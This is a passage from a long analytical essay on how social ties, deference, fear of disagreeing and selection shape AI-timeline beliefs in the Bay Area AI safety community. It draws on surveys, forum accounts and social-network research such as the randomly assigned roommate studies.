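Respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and themselves. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, and each was named about twice as often as anyone ranked below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third made little difference.

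Clarke and a co-author then grouped the sources that relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy cluster, along with Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which bases its forecast partly on estimates of the brain's computing power. They put Yudkowsky and MIRI in another cluster and Kokotajlo in a third by himself. Someone who deferred to Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano might therefore have thought they were consulting three independent experts when much of the reasoning was shared. Karnofsky and Christiano were also housemates in 2017, although that doesn't show that either changed the other's timelines.

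The survey probably understates deference. Respondents may have wanted to appear independent, and those who named a less famous forecaster may have been deferring to Cotra indirectly. One respondent later thought they had probably been too eager to list their own "inside view". They said their view came at least as much from "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs" as from weighing evidence. Even when they believed they had their own opinion, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had reached them through the people around them.

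This is only one person's account, but it describes the mechanism. The survey can't show how common the mechanism was, because Clarke didn't ask how much weight people gave each name or whether they knew the person. The respondents were also self-selected forum users, not a sample of the Bay Area. The names have probably changed, because the survey took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

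More recent interviews give mixed evidence on deference. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to avoid deferring to others. The interviewer found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. For example, seven experts thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to current language models, while four expected something quite different. Some of the 17 still named "not enough independent thought" among the field's mistakes. Nobody from MIRI took part, and there was no comparison group to show whether the request not to defer changed any answers.

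### Independent impressions

A person's *independent impression* is what they would believe if they gave no weight to what others believe, and their *all-things-considered* view is what they believe after giving it weight. Someone whose own reading of the evidence points to 2050 might settle on 2040 after learning that better-informed friends say 2030. Both dates are honest answers to "What's your timeline?", and people rarely say which one they are giving.

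An impression can be independent even when the argument for it came from a friend. If a housemate argues that computing power will run short in 2029, a listener who checks the figures and agrees has formed an independent view, whereas one who agrees only because the housemate is clever is deferring.

In practice, learning from friends is hard to distinguish from deferring to them. Clarke announced the survey in an October 2022 post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. One commenter on the post argued that technical reasons often serve as an excuse to defer. The listener thinks that the argument persuaded them, when they mostly trusted the speaker. A friend may also not mention the best counterargument, or may not know it, and friends who share an office have probably heard many of the same arguments.

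Communities also dismiss some views too readily. Another commenter on the post gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning alone can lead to human-level AI. If people distrust Marcus enough, hearing his doubts might make them expect such AI sooner. The DeGroot model can't represent this reaction, because its weights can't be negative.

### The case for deferring

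Most people who need a timeline can't spend months producing one. A student deciding whether to finish a doctorate has good reason to consult people who have studied the question for years. Friends can also pass on unpublished information. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that people in the field never write down many of their ideas, and share some only over lunch at AI companies and shared offices.

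Pooling opinions can work well even when people do it imperfectly. Suppose five friends' timelines are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 years. If they weight everyone equally, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 years. If one friend gets 32% of the weight and the others get 17% each, the standard deviation rises only to about 4.7 years. A group that pays too much attention to one friend still does much better than any member would alone, although the benefit shrinks if their errors are correlated.

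Golub and Jackson prove that averaging brings everyone in a very large group close to the truth exactly when the most influential person's share of influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. How ties are arranged can matter more than how many there are. In a group of 100, someone with three ties to everybody else would have only 2.9% of the influence if each pair of the others had one tie. If the other 99 instead listened only to themselves and that person, the share would be 43%, and it would stay near that level however large the group became.

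Bay Area AI safety probably falls between these extremes. People there talk to many colleagues, but the survey suggests that a lot of them also listened to the same few forecasters.

Deferring can hurt the group even when it helps the individual, because if everyone adopts the best available forecast, fewer people look for its mistakes or develop an alternative. But aog suggests that a tight group with a shared framework can develop proposals that seem odd to outsiders, which makes original work more likely.

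People who want to defer also have to choose an expert, which itself takes judgment. Professional forecasters may have the best track records, and company leaders may have the best inside information, but neither group is neutral. One forum user half-jokingly considered rolling a die to pick a forecaster and planning a career around that forecaster's timeline.

### Saying whom you defer to

In a post, Clarke suspects that everyone is treating everyone else's timelines as independent when they might all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke warns that this could make people too confident and could lead those who talk to each other most to converge for no good reason. Clarke adds that differences between groups can be useful if each group does serious work based on its own assumptions.

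The proposed remedy is for people who give a timeline to say how they got it, and for people who request one to ask where it came from. Someone might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model and got 2030, but that they can't vouch for its assumptions. Someone else might admit that they have no view and don't know whom to trust.

This would have helped the newcomer who asked Ana and her four friends. If each friend had said "2040, but half of that is Ana", the newcomer could have worked out that the friends had started at 2050 and calculated the correct average of 2046. It would have been even easier if the friends had also given their independent impressions.

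One commenter on the post had asked people online where their timelines came from and often got no answer. The commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said that AI was about to reach a particular milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter questioned a couple of them and traced the claim through other people to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring gave everyone the correct answer, but a listener who treated their statements as independent evidence would have been much too confident in it.

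Some people now adjust what they say to avoid starting such a chain. For this reason, a commenter on *Broad timelines*, a more recent EA Forum post, gives probabilities close to their independent impression. Giving weight to other people's views would make their forecast a little wider and its median later, but would also raise the probability they assign to very short timelines. They add that their impression is never fully independent, because it comes from talking to many people.

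The practice works only if people know where their beliefs came from and are willing to tell others. Someone who picked up a predicted date over a year of dinner conversations may not be able to name a source, and someone whose independent impression differs sharply from their friends' may prefer to keep quiet about it.

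## The price of disagreeing when one tie carries several goods

People who disagree with their friends may keep quiet because they fear a bad reaction. The fear could be stronger when the friends are also housemates, employers or funders. Members of the community have described this kind of pressure in posts since at least 2018, and other members have disputed many of the details. The accounts show that some people held back their opinions about AI. They are much weaker evidence that overlapping ties were the reason, or that anyone's beliefs changed as a result.

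The argument has five steps:

1. Disagreeing with people can cost their approval.
2. In a multiplex tie, the same people also control something else, such as a home, a job or a grant.
3. Disagreement therefore costs more than it would among people with separate ties.
4. People who face that cost voice their disagreement less.
5. In time, some of them come to believe what they have left unchallenged.

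### How overlap changes the cost

Suppose someone has a friend, a landlord and a boss, and values the three relationships equally. Each person who hears their unpopular opinion about AI has a 10% chance of taking offence and ending the relationship. The table compares having three different people in these roles with having one person who fills all three and, if offended, withdraws from all of them.

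| | Three separate people | One person in all three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from telling only the friend | 0.1 relationships | 0.3 relationships |
| Average loss from publishing the opinion | 0.3 relationships | 0.3 relationships |
| Chance of losing something by publishing | 27% | 10% |
| Chance of losing everything by publishing | 0.1% | 10% |

A private remark does three times as much damage when the roles overlap. A public post does the same damage on average whether the roles overlap or not, but overlap makes the writer less likely to lose anything and a hundred times as likely to lose a friend, a job and a home together. Someone who could cope with losing a friend or a job, but not all three in the same week, has good reason to be more careful.

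In practice, landlords and employers outside the community rarely care what anyone thinks about AI timelines. If the roles are separate and only the friend might take offence, a person who publishes loses 0.1 relationships on average, so overlap also increases the expected loss from disagreeing publicly.

However, an offended friend may not withdraw everything. If the friend would end the tenancy one time in five, and the job equally often, the average loss falls from 0.3 to 0.14. People who know each other well may also be harder to offend. If the chance of a bad reaction drops from 10% to 3%, the average loss is 0.09 even when an offended friend withdraws everything, which is less than the average loss from telling someone who is only a friend. The argument therefore depends on how often disagreements about AI offend people, and how often offence in one part of a relationship affects the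 others.

### Does disagreement cost approval?

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, has given the most detailed account of pressure to agree about AI timelines. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls that in early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. Leaders at MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner. Taylor disagreed and writes that there was "quite a lot of effort" to convince her. Someone told her that if she doubted AI was coming soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at reasoning about how to reason. She later added that Yudkowsky would reject that way of arguing.

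Taylor had met many of her friends through LessWrong and MIRI, spent most of her social life in the community, and counted a housemate among her most important friends. But she doesn't report that anyone threatened her home or her job because of her timelines. She also doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI when Taylor published her account, replied publicly. He recognised some of the conversations and thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt she had misunderstood him. His detailed example was about a plan for using advanced AI, so his reply doesn't settle whether anyone pressed her to change her forecast. He also worried that seeing a former employer respond to criticism might discourage people from criticising their own. Taylor thanked him, said the reply had made her feel better, and linked to it from her post.

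Readers' votes on the post are mixed evidence. In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor reports that it had a score above 200 before Scott Alexander criticised it in a comment. Its score then fell to 61, while his comment reached 382. So LessWrong readers at first rewarded public criticism of two of the community's central institutions, but many turned against it after a popular writer objected. They may have been deferring to Alexander, but he had also made new claims. For example, he said Taylor had left out the influence of a rival circle that regarded MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. The man he placed at the centre of that circle disagreed with his account. If dissenters have a circle of their own, it can replace some of the approval they lose.

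In *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer writes that other effective altruists who shared her worries about the movement had kept quiet because they feared losing respect or funding. She thought members admired intelligence so much that objecting had become risky, because someone puzzled by a leader's decision might simply have misunderstood it, and speaking up could make them look slow. In her experience, members welcomed small disagreements but were likely to treat someone who questioned the movement's basic assumptions as an outsider.

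Cremer described her own impressions from 2015 to 2020, and she gives no count of the people who confided in her. One reader replied that effective altruism was "far better on this metric than almost all other subcultures or movements". Another reader thought that the people closest to the work were more sceptical and deferred less than those on the edges. Neither reply contradicts Cremer's account, because a group can tolerate more dissent than most and still miss a lot of criticism. Members who feel free to speak are also more likely to reply to a post like hers.

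Some of the pressure was private. In October 2022 the head of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, wrote that several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts or threaten their authors with moderation. One topic they objected to was whether OpenAI took alignment seriously. None of them had first posted a reply disputing the post they wanted removed. A writer who heard about such requests would learn that a post could annoy important people even if none of them objected publicly.

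### What else is at stake

Housing is the clearest example of something expensive that a person can lose by falling out with housemates. One San Francisco resident described a four-bedroom flat that was listed at $6,500 a month in 2022 and at $9,000 after its tenants left. The resident's group stayed in the same building, where California's rent protections kept their increase to about 2% over four years. With the same increase, the group that left could have saved $28,440 a year compared with the new asking rent, or $7,110 each, by staying. Someone who moved out after a quarrel would give up a similar saving, while the housemates who stayed would keep theirs.

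None of the accounts describes anyone losing a home because of their views on AI. One resident of an all-rationalist house found that effective altruist topics came up there "relatively rarely", and suspected that outsiders would prompt more discussion because they would need things explained. Another person, whom two housemates had found very hard to live with, thought the experience had strengthened their friendships once they moved apart. This is only one side of the story, and the friction was over sharing a home, but it suggests that conflict in one part of a relationship doesn't always spread to the others.

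Staff at CFAR took part in "circling", a group practice that involves a good deal of emotional openness. One staff member boycotted the sessions for several months after new colleagues joined, until CFAR insisted that attending was part of the job. This shows that an employer in the community could make personal closeness a condition of work, though the dispute wasn't about AI.

Lightcone's Berkeley office was another benefit that depended on other people's goodwill. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. About 40 people used the office in a typical week in mid-2022, so the monthly cost was roughly $2,750 per user, more than the rent of a private room nearby. Lightcone's head later regretted giving in to "a very strong social pressure" to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward. People could therefore miss out on a place for social reasons, though he did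 not say that anyone lost one for their opinions.

The office closed in March 2023. A colleague explained that its users had not invested much in one another, partly because the office didn't involve other parts of their lives, such as socialising. Few new projects had come out of it except among people with a long history together. Many users may therefore have had only one kind of tie to most of the others, so people who share an office don't necessarily all belong to the same group of friends.

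Grants provide the best evidence that opinions can cost money. After leaving MIRI, Taylor ran a small research organisation that had received money through a regranting body. A representative of that body told her that her organisation would be more likely to get funding if she wrote fewer "accusatory" blog posts. She wasn't sure she believed this, because criticism might also have made her seem more important. Another member replied that some funders strongly welcomed criticism, while others seemed more concerned with protecting effective altruism's image.

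Funders can also penalise disagreement without meaning to. *What actually is "value-alignment"?* argues that effective altruists who call someone "value-aligned" usually mean that the person accepts a whole package of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just that they want to do the most good possible. A grantmaker who uses the word this way might turn down an applicant for disagreeing with part of the package, while believing they were judging the applicant's commitment to doing good.

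Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He recalls its staff telling him that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on the views in two of its reports. One report put the median date for human-level AI about 30 years away, and the other put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky considered both estimates badly wrong. He asks for evidence that anyone with much shorter timelines or higher estimates of the danger controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. He doesn't count invitations to parties or to give dissenting talks as evidence, because an organisation can be friendly to dissenters without giving them power.

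If Yudkowsky is right, MIRI's staff could lose a grant because of their beliefs and still keep their friends at the funder. Losing the grant would be a real penalty for disagreeing, but it requires only a funding tie, and any applicant with the same views would have faced it.

People with inside knowledge disputed his account. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one of them estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work that assumed shorter timelines and greater danger than the two reports suggested. This commenter said many staff had believed timelines were shorter and the danger greater, and thought they could do more good if that was the case. Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy's contest for arguments that might change its mind gave all the prize money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk.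 If so, Open Philanthropy did pay for disagreement, but only the kind that made the problem look less urgent.

In an essay that also came up in the discussion, Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had spoken with most about AI. He told readers that the three were close friends of his and warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers. An applicant who disagreed with them would have been disagreeing with friends of the person running the foundation.

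### Other reasons for silence

Even when people clearly did keep quiet, fear of losing several things at once was only one possible reason. A researcher whom MIRI used to fund thinks its extreme pessimism is overconfident, but did not feel comfortable saying so while MIRI was paying, even though MIRI had never applied any pressure. "It still feels unnerving to criticize the people who write your paycheck," the researcher explained. Many employees feel the same even when their bosses are not their friends.

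Others kept quiet because they thought talking was dangerous. People discouraged Taylor from publishing a forecast, arguing that a serious public discussion of timelines among rationalists would make AI arrive sooner. MIRI also told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. One commenter said such secrecy between colleagues "seems nuts", while another pointed out that it is normal among military contractors.

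People with short timelines also worried about speaking openly. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Taylor had expected AI later than her colleagues did, and these people expected it sooner than most. Since both had reasons to keep quiet, the silence didn't favour longer or shorter timelines.

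A commenter on an earlier essay by Taylor suggested, as a partial solution, that forecasters could publish their probabilities for each date and say roughly how much of the forecast rested on reasons they were unwilling to share. Readers would then know that a view existed and that they could not check all of it.

People may also say nothing because they expect to be ignored. Yudkowsky disliked the title of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how advanced AI might develop, because he thought naming a year would damage the team's credibility. He did not object at the time because he expected it to have no effect. One author, for whom the title had not been the first choice, replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky had almost nothing to lose by objecting, but he stayed silent because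 he misjudged how people he knew would respond.

*Anthropic Is Not Your Friend* argues that people in AI safety have many incentives not to criticise the companies building the most advanced models. It also says that many effective altruists and rationalists mistake a respected person's silence about someone for admiration. If so, a researcher who withholds criticism of Anthropic to avoid upsetting a friend there also gives others a false impression of the researcher's opinion of the company.

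Other members doubt that such friendships matter much. In a separate argument about Anthropic's social ties, one commenter said they had lived with people they disagreed with and would state those disagreements publicly. They wanted critics to focus on what people had done and read less into who had been roommates. Another thought that Anthropic's leaders had very different views from most effective altruists in AI safety, despite the social overlap. But it is easier to say you would criticise a friend than to do it. A better test would compare what people with and without friends at a company wrote about the same decision.

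### From silence to belief

Taylor's case shows that pressure can affect what people say without permanently changing what they think. She recalls finding it hard for many months to reject the view of the people around her. Yet in 2021, after years of contact with people who expected AI sooner than she did, she still had a "long-standing disagreement" about timelines, and a member who replied to her had much shorter ones.

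Someone else she describes did change their mind. This person noticed that their timelines kept getting shorter and decided to make the whole change at once. That is sound reasoning when the changes come from evidence, because a forecaster who expects the evidence to keep pointing in one direction should move that way now. But if the changes come from friends repeating their opinion, the forecaster is only giving in to the repetition early.

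New evidence could also explain why people at MIRI shortened their timelines. According to a later account from MIRI, various people there moved their median dates to between 2030 and 2040 during 2016 and 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, which had impressed many AI researchers. Taylor's account doesn't separate the effect of AlphaGo's win from that of colleagues' opinions.

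A forecaster who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% found it suspicious that people who moved to the Bay Area often came to see the risk as higher. The forecaster thought leaders there associated short timelines and high risk with being rational, which gave newcomers a strong social incentive to find the arguments convincing. The forecaster also felt pressure to fully accept Soares's argument against one method of estimating risk, when it would have been more reasonable to give it some weight.

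One commenter agreed that some social pressure existed but thought there was more in the opposite direction outside the community, where the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction and most people are embarrassed to take it seriously. The commenter had needed time, and friends who would discuss the subject, before they could weigh the arguments properly. If that is common, moving to Berkeley could change people's minds by removing one kind of pressure as well as by adding another. An observer who saw only the change in their estimates couldn't tell which had happened.

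Readers who suspect such pressure may give less weight to what they hear. A careers adviser who lived outside the Bay Area scene described partly deferring "at a discount" to well-informed people with high risk estimates, and arriving at an estimate near 5%. The adviser noticed that this could reward exaggeration. If outsiders halve every estimate, a researcher who believes 20% and wants to convince them of 20% has to say 40%. Someone replied that the incentive could exist but that they hadn't seen anyone act on it.

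Lightcone's head reported that many alignment researchers had told him they found it hard to think clearly in the current social environment, and many said they had better thoughts after leaving Berkeley or getting some distance from the core of the community. He wasn't sure the evidence supported them. People who leave may also think better because they have fewer meetings and parties, or they may just feel relieved.

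For *The Seeker's Game*, a visitor to Berkeley in February 2023 asked people when they had found it difficult to voice an opinion and, separately, which topics were hard to think clearly about because of social pressure. Asking about speech and thought separately was a good idea. But both questions prompt people to recall problems, and the visitor held fewer than ten formal interviews, so the results can't show how common either problem was.

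Silence can also change other people's beliefs, even when the silent people keep their own. Suppose ten members of a group expect AI to arrive soon and ten don't, but six of the second ten keep quiet. A newcomer who hears only the other fourteen may conclude that about 71% of the group expects AI soon, and may then adopt the apparent majority view.

Private forecasts can reveal disagreement that a newcomer would miss. In 2017 Toby Ord asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to draw their probability curves for human-level AI without seeing one another's answers. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Fear of standing out in the room could not have produced the cluster of five dates between 2032 and 2035, but earlier social influence could have, since the colleagues had presumably discussed the subject before. The two colleagues with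 the latest dates privately disagreed with the rest by decades.

### Which way the pressure runs

In a 2019 essay, before she wrote about her time at MIRI, Taylor argued that incentives made AI timelines too short, because people attract money and attention by announcing that a powerful technology is nearly here, and critics who doubt it can become unpopular. Alexander replied that she could have written an equally convincing essay about a bias towards long timelines, and that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked for non-profits, so they had no AI product to sell. Another commenter countered that non-profits and universities have their own reason to exaggerate, because the public needs expert advice more when a new technology is dangerous.

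Several readers thought that most AI researchers were instead under pressure to favour long timelines. In 2019 long timelines were the respectable view in the wider field, and researchers remembered earlier periods when excitement about AI had collapsed and they had lost funding. Someone who predicted human-level AI within ten years risked looking gullible at a machine learning conference, whereas Taylor felt out of place at MIRI for doubting it. Taylor accepted that some pressures favoured mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, but thought that the pressures favouring short timelines were having big effects.

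Both accounts could be accurate, because different people may reward different views. If Yudkowsky is right about Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher who forecast a short timeline in the late 2010s might have pleased colleagues but worried a funder. Such pressures would push people towards the views of whoever they most depended on, rather than the whole community towards one forecast. Colleagues within an organisation could then agree with one another while different organisations disagreed widely.

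### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left their jobs at Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that planned to build the virtual workplaces and training data that AI would need to automate the whole economy. Many people in AI safety wanted automation to slow down, and the three founders publicly disagreed. They expected automation to create enormous wealth and were not convinced by the standard arguments for an AI catastrophe.

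They soon drew criticism on the EA Forum. The post reporting the news called it "broadly bad" that people from a safety-focused organisation had left to speed up AI. A commenter asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised the money. Another discussed the suggestion that organisations like Epoch should hire people with more closely shared values. That would make disagreeing riskier, because a dissenter might not be hired at all.

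Some of the founders' defenders doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation, since it studied trends in AI and had not taken a position on how dangerous AI was. Others pointed out that Barnett had been open about his unusual opinions. One commenter suspected that people alleged betrayal mostly because of which side the founders had taken, since nobody had shown that they had broken a promise.

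Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed there but supported the new company. He had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and he said his staff held a variety of views. He had tried to be open about this, but he changed his mind often and found it time-consuming to announce every change, which is an ordinary reason for silence unrelated to fear.

The episode confirms that people can lose approval by disagreeing, but these three spoke and acted anyway. They had investors, so they no longer depended on AI safety donors. They also left together, so each of them kept two colleagues who supported the decision. Overlapping ties among dissenters may therefore make it easier to disagree, although overlapping ties to the people they disagree with may make it harder. The three didn't need to share a forecast, since Barnett and Erdil's estimates of when AI would transform the economy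 had been about 20 years apart.

Mechanize is a poor guide to how most dissenters fare, though. The three researchers behind it were well known and had investors, so they had much more to fall back on than a junior researcher who depends on one grant. Forum threads also don't discuss people who decide to keep quiet.

### Keeping friends and work apart

In early 2018 a commenter on LessWrong advised anyone who wanted to work on AI risk to study the subject alone, preferably at some distance from others doing the same, and to keep their friends separate from their work. The commenter had noticed depressed rationalists in Berkeley whose self-esteem depended on contributing to AI safety, and compared them to graduate students who judge one another by their research. Friends who valued them for other reasons would make failure hurt less. Such friends would also make it easier to disagree with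 colleagues, although the commenter didn't discuss this.

Someone who follows the commenter's advice gives up the help of housemates who care about the same problem and have the right skills, and may hear about new results and jobs later than others. Cremer, who worried about too much agreement, also saw why people like to work with such housemates. They have less to explain to one another and can get more done.

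Savings would give a researcher some of the same independence without the loss of any friends. The commenter was replying to a post that urged readers with enough money to live on for three years to leave their jobs and study AI full-time. The commenter thought this was more honest than asking for donations, because the person making the argument had less to gain. A researcher with three years' expenses saved can also lose a grant or a cheap room without having to leave the field. Few junior researchers in Berkeley have that much money, so the people with the most to lose by disagreeing are probably also the least able to afford this independence.

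## Selection and shared evidence as rival explanations

Friends can hold the same view of AI even if neither has ever persuaded the other or feared the other's reaction. They may have become friends because they already agreed, which network researchers call *selection* or homophily. Or the same evidence may have convinced each of them separately, which makes the evidence a *common cause*. Both happen in the community, and records of who knows whom and who believes what rarely show how much of the agreement comes from social influence. Researchers have managed to isolate influence in other groups, and found that it was real but usually modest.

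### What each explanation predicts

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use the example of two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump, they may have become friends because they both enjoy danger, or the bridge may be collapsing. Stopping Joey would help stop Ian only if Joey had inspired him.

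The three explanations also differ about who should change their mind, and when.

| | Who changes their mind | When people come to agree | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | People whose friends or colleagues disagree with them | After the tie forms | One person's belief, then the other's |
| Selection | Possibly nobody | Before the tie forms | The shared belief, then the tie |
| Common cause | Everyone who sees the evidence, whoever their friends are | Soon after the evidence appears | The evidence, then everyone's belief at about the same time |

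Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is an example of a response to a common cause. It revises a forecast after OpenAI's release of GPT-5, partly based on how fast AI systems were improving on METR's tests. A stranger in another country could have read the same results and made the same revision.

Real cases don't always fit the table neatly. A researcher who hears about an unreleased model from a housemate will change their forecast before strangers do, which looks like influence even if the researcher is responding only to evidence of the model's abilities. People may also choose friends who reason as they do, rather than friends who share their conclusions. Two people who both trust trend lines might move in together when their AI timelines are ten years apart, then independently arrive at the same date after seeing the same graph. An observer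 who saw them agree only after they became housemates might wrongly attribute the agreement to their conversations.

### Evidence of selection

CFAR's 2017 impact report has the best figures on why people moved to the Bay Area. Among workshop participants whose expected impact CFAR judged to have increased, 29% said they had moved there because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the others. CFAR may have given some people this rating partly because they moved, since living near the relevant organisations makes it easier to work at one.

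These people had selected themselves at least twice before they arrived, first by choosing to attend a workshop on reasoning and then by liking what they found enough to move for it. However, CFAR's figures don't show what they thought about AI before the workshop, or whether they changed their minds after the move. The workshop may have changed some of their beliefs, and those new beliefs may then have led them to Berkeley. In that case, influence and selection both contributed to their agreement with their new neighbours.

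Housing is another source of selection. An advert for one of the Ward Street houses said the residents wanted "rationalist-adjacent people" to move in. This would have appealed mostly to people who already knew the community's arguments, though the advert didn't require any particular view of AI.

Outside the community, people also prefer housemates who resemble them. The Economist's *Strange bedfellows* describes a study in which students at an American university rated pairs of fictitious flatmates from one to seven. Belonging to another political party lowered a flatmate's rating by 0.56 points, more than any of the other 40 or so attributes. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI timelines, which probably matter less to most people than party loyalty does.

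PoliSciData's *College Roommates Shape Voting as Much as Parents* describes research by Matthew Pietryka and Brad Gomez. They used Florida State University housing records to compare 199 pairs of roommates who had chosen each other with 225 pairs assigned by the university. Of the pairs who chose each other, 32% had gone to the same high school, compared with 2% of the assigned pairs.

In the 2021 survey of AI risk researchers, the clearest difference between employers was the extreme pessimism of MIRI staff, which selection could explain. Someone who thought alignment was easy would have had little reason to apply there. Departures can also change an organisation's average view. If seven employees put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and three put it at 5%, the average is 29.5%. If those three resign, the average rises to 40% without anyone changing their mind.

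Selection hasn't removed all disagreement, since colleagues at Epoch AI had AI timelines decades apart. Employers and housemates also select for many things besides opinions, such as programming skill and tidiness.

### Why observation rarely separates them

Suppose a researcher surveys 80 pairs of housemates twice, a year apart, and classifies each person's timeline as short or long.

| Timelines in the first survey | Pairs | Timelines in the second survey |
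|---|---|---|
| Both short | 10 | All 10 pairs still both short |
| One short, one long | 20 | All 20 pairs now both short |
| Both long | 50 | 10 pairs now both short, 40 still both long |

Everyone who had a long timeline and a housemate with a short one changed their mind, compared with only 20% of those whose housemate also had a long timeline. Powerful influence may explain the difference. In the 20 mixed pairs, the person with the short timeline may have persuaded the other. In ten more pairs, one housemate may have heard a good argument elsewhere and repeated it at home.

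But the same table could arise if nobody had influenced anybody. Suppose 40 of the pairs are people who trust trend lines and chose to live together for that reason, while the other 40 pairs distrust trend lines. Everyone who trusts them eventually arrives at a short timeline independently, and half have done so by the first survey. On average, that gives ten pairs in which both people have a short timeline, 20 in which only one does and ten in which neither does. By the second survey, everyone who trusts trend lines has a short timeline, and the people who distrust them haven't changed their views.

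A common cause could also produce the same table. The first 40 pairs might be colleagues at an AI company that showed an impressive unreleased model to half of them before the first survey and to the rest afterwards.

The explanations differ only in what they imply would have happened in other circumstances. If the 20 mixed pairs had moved apart after the first survey, the influence explanation implies that most of the people with long timelines would have kept those timelines, while the selection explanation implies that all 20 would still have changed their minds.

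The researcher could have settled whether selection was responsible by asking people if they trusted trend lines. If it was, everyone who trusted them would have had a short timeline, whatever their housemate thought. But it is hard to know what to ask, because people also choose friends for their temperament, their taste in arguments and many other things that might affect a forecast.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that this is a general problem. A housemate's past forecast is a clue to that person's hidden traits and, because the two housemates chose each other, to the other's traits as well. Those traits help predict the other's next forecast, so one housemate's past forecast can predict the other's next one without any influence between them. Controlling for each person's own earlier forecast doesn't remove the problem, and neither does a bigger sample. Researchers need either strong assumptions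 or measurements of the traits that shape the beliefs or of those that shape the ties.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains that shared surroundings cause similar trouble. It also warns that data rich enough to rule out selection are very expensive to collect, and that existing network data are unlikely to be good enough.

One-way ties can suggest influence where there is only selection. Many people defer to a few well-known forecasters who don't defer to them. If the forecasters influence their followers, the followers' forecasts should track the forecasters' earlier ones more closely than the other way round. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people with selection but no influence. People tended to name friends whose hidden trait was close to average, so the people they named differed systematically from the people who named them.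 As a result, people tracked the friends they named more closely than the reverse in about 77% of 5,000 simulations, as influence would predict, when chance alone would give about 50%.

Influence and selection can also combine to suggest a false cause. In another of their simulations, people mostly befriended others who shared a fixed trait and copied choices from friends at random. The trait soon predicted people's choices without influencing those choices, and the association reversed during a single run. Mathematicians in AI safety who mostly talk to other mathematicians could drift into pessimism in the same way. A survey might then find that mathematicians were unusually worried, and a reader might wrongly infer that mathematical training helps people see the danger.

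### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski described a related obstacle in 1993. Researchers often try to explain a person's belief by the average belief in their group, but that average consists of the members' own beliefs. Manski called this the *reflection problem*. Suppose a survey of shared houses finds that everyone's forecast fits this formula:

timeline = 2045 − own years of experience with AI models − average years of experience in the house

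Someone with one year of experience lives in a house where the average is three years, and has a timeline of 2041. Influence could explain this if each person's independent impression is 2045 minus twice their years of experience, and they then move halfway towards the average forecast in their house. This person would start at 2043, the house average would be 2039, and they would settle on 2041.

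Alternatively, people may give no weight to their housemates' forecasts, and those with short timelines may prefer to live with people who have a lot of experience. If that preference is strong enough, the formula is identical, and the researcher could not tell which explanation was right, however many houses they surveyed.

Manski studied influence from a group's average. Shalizi and Thomas show that hidden traits still prevent researchers from isolating influence when they map each person's individual contacts.

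### Roommates who didn't choose each other

When an American university assigns roommates at random, they start out no more alike than any other two students. Selection then can't explain why roommates become more alike than other pairs, and neither can news that reaches the whole campus, because it affects every pair.

Logan Strother and colleagues surveyed 1,641 first-year students at two universities in 2009 and 2010. The students placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right before they arrived and again the following spring (Ellwood 2021, *College students’ political views shift closer to their roommates’ views over time*). A student's position in spring was related to their roommate's starting position, even after the researchers controlled for the student's own starting position.

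The effect was modest. Only 24% of students gave a different answer the second time, and in *College roommates influence each other’s political ideology*, Strother (2021) concludes that ideology didn't change much overall. Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates’ political views* (2020) reports that more than three-quarters of students whose roommate had different politics didn't change their answer, and that more than three-quarters of those who did moved towards their roommate. If both figures were exactly three-quarters, about 19% would have moved towards their roommate and 6% away.

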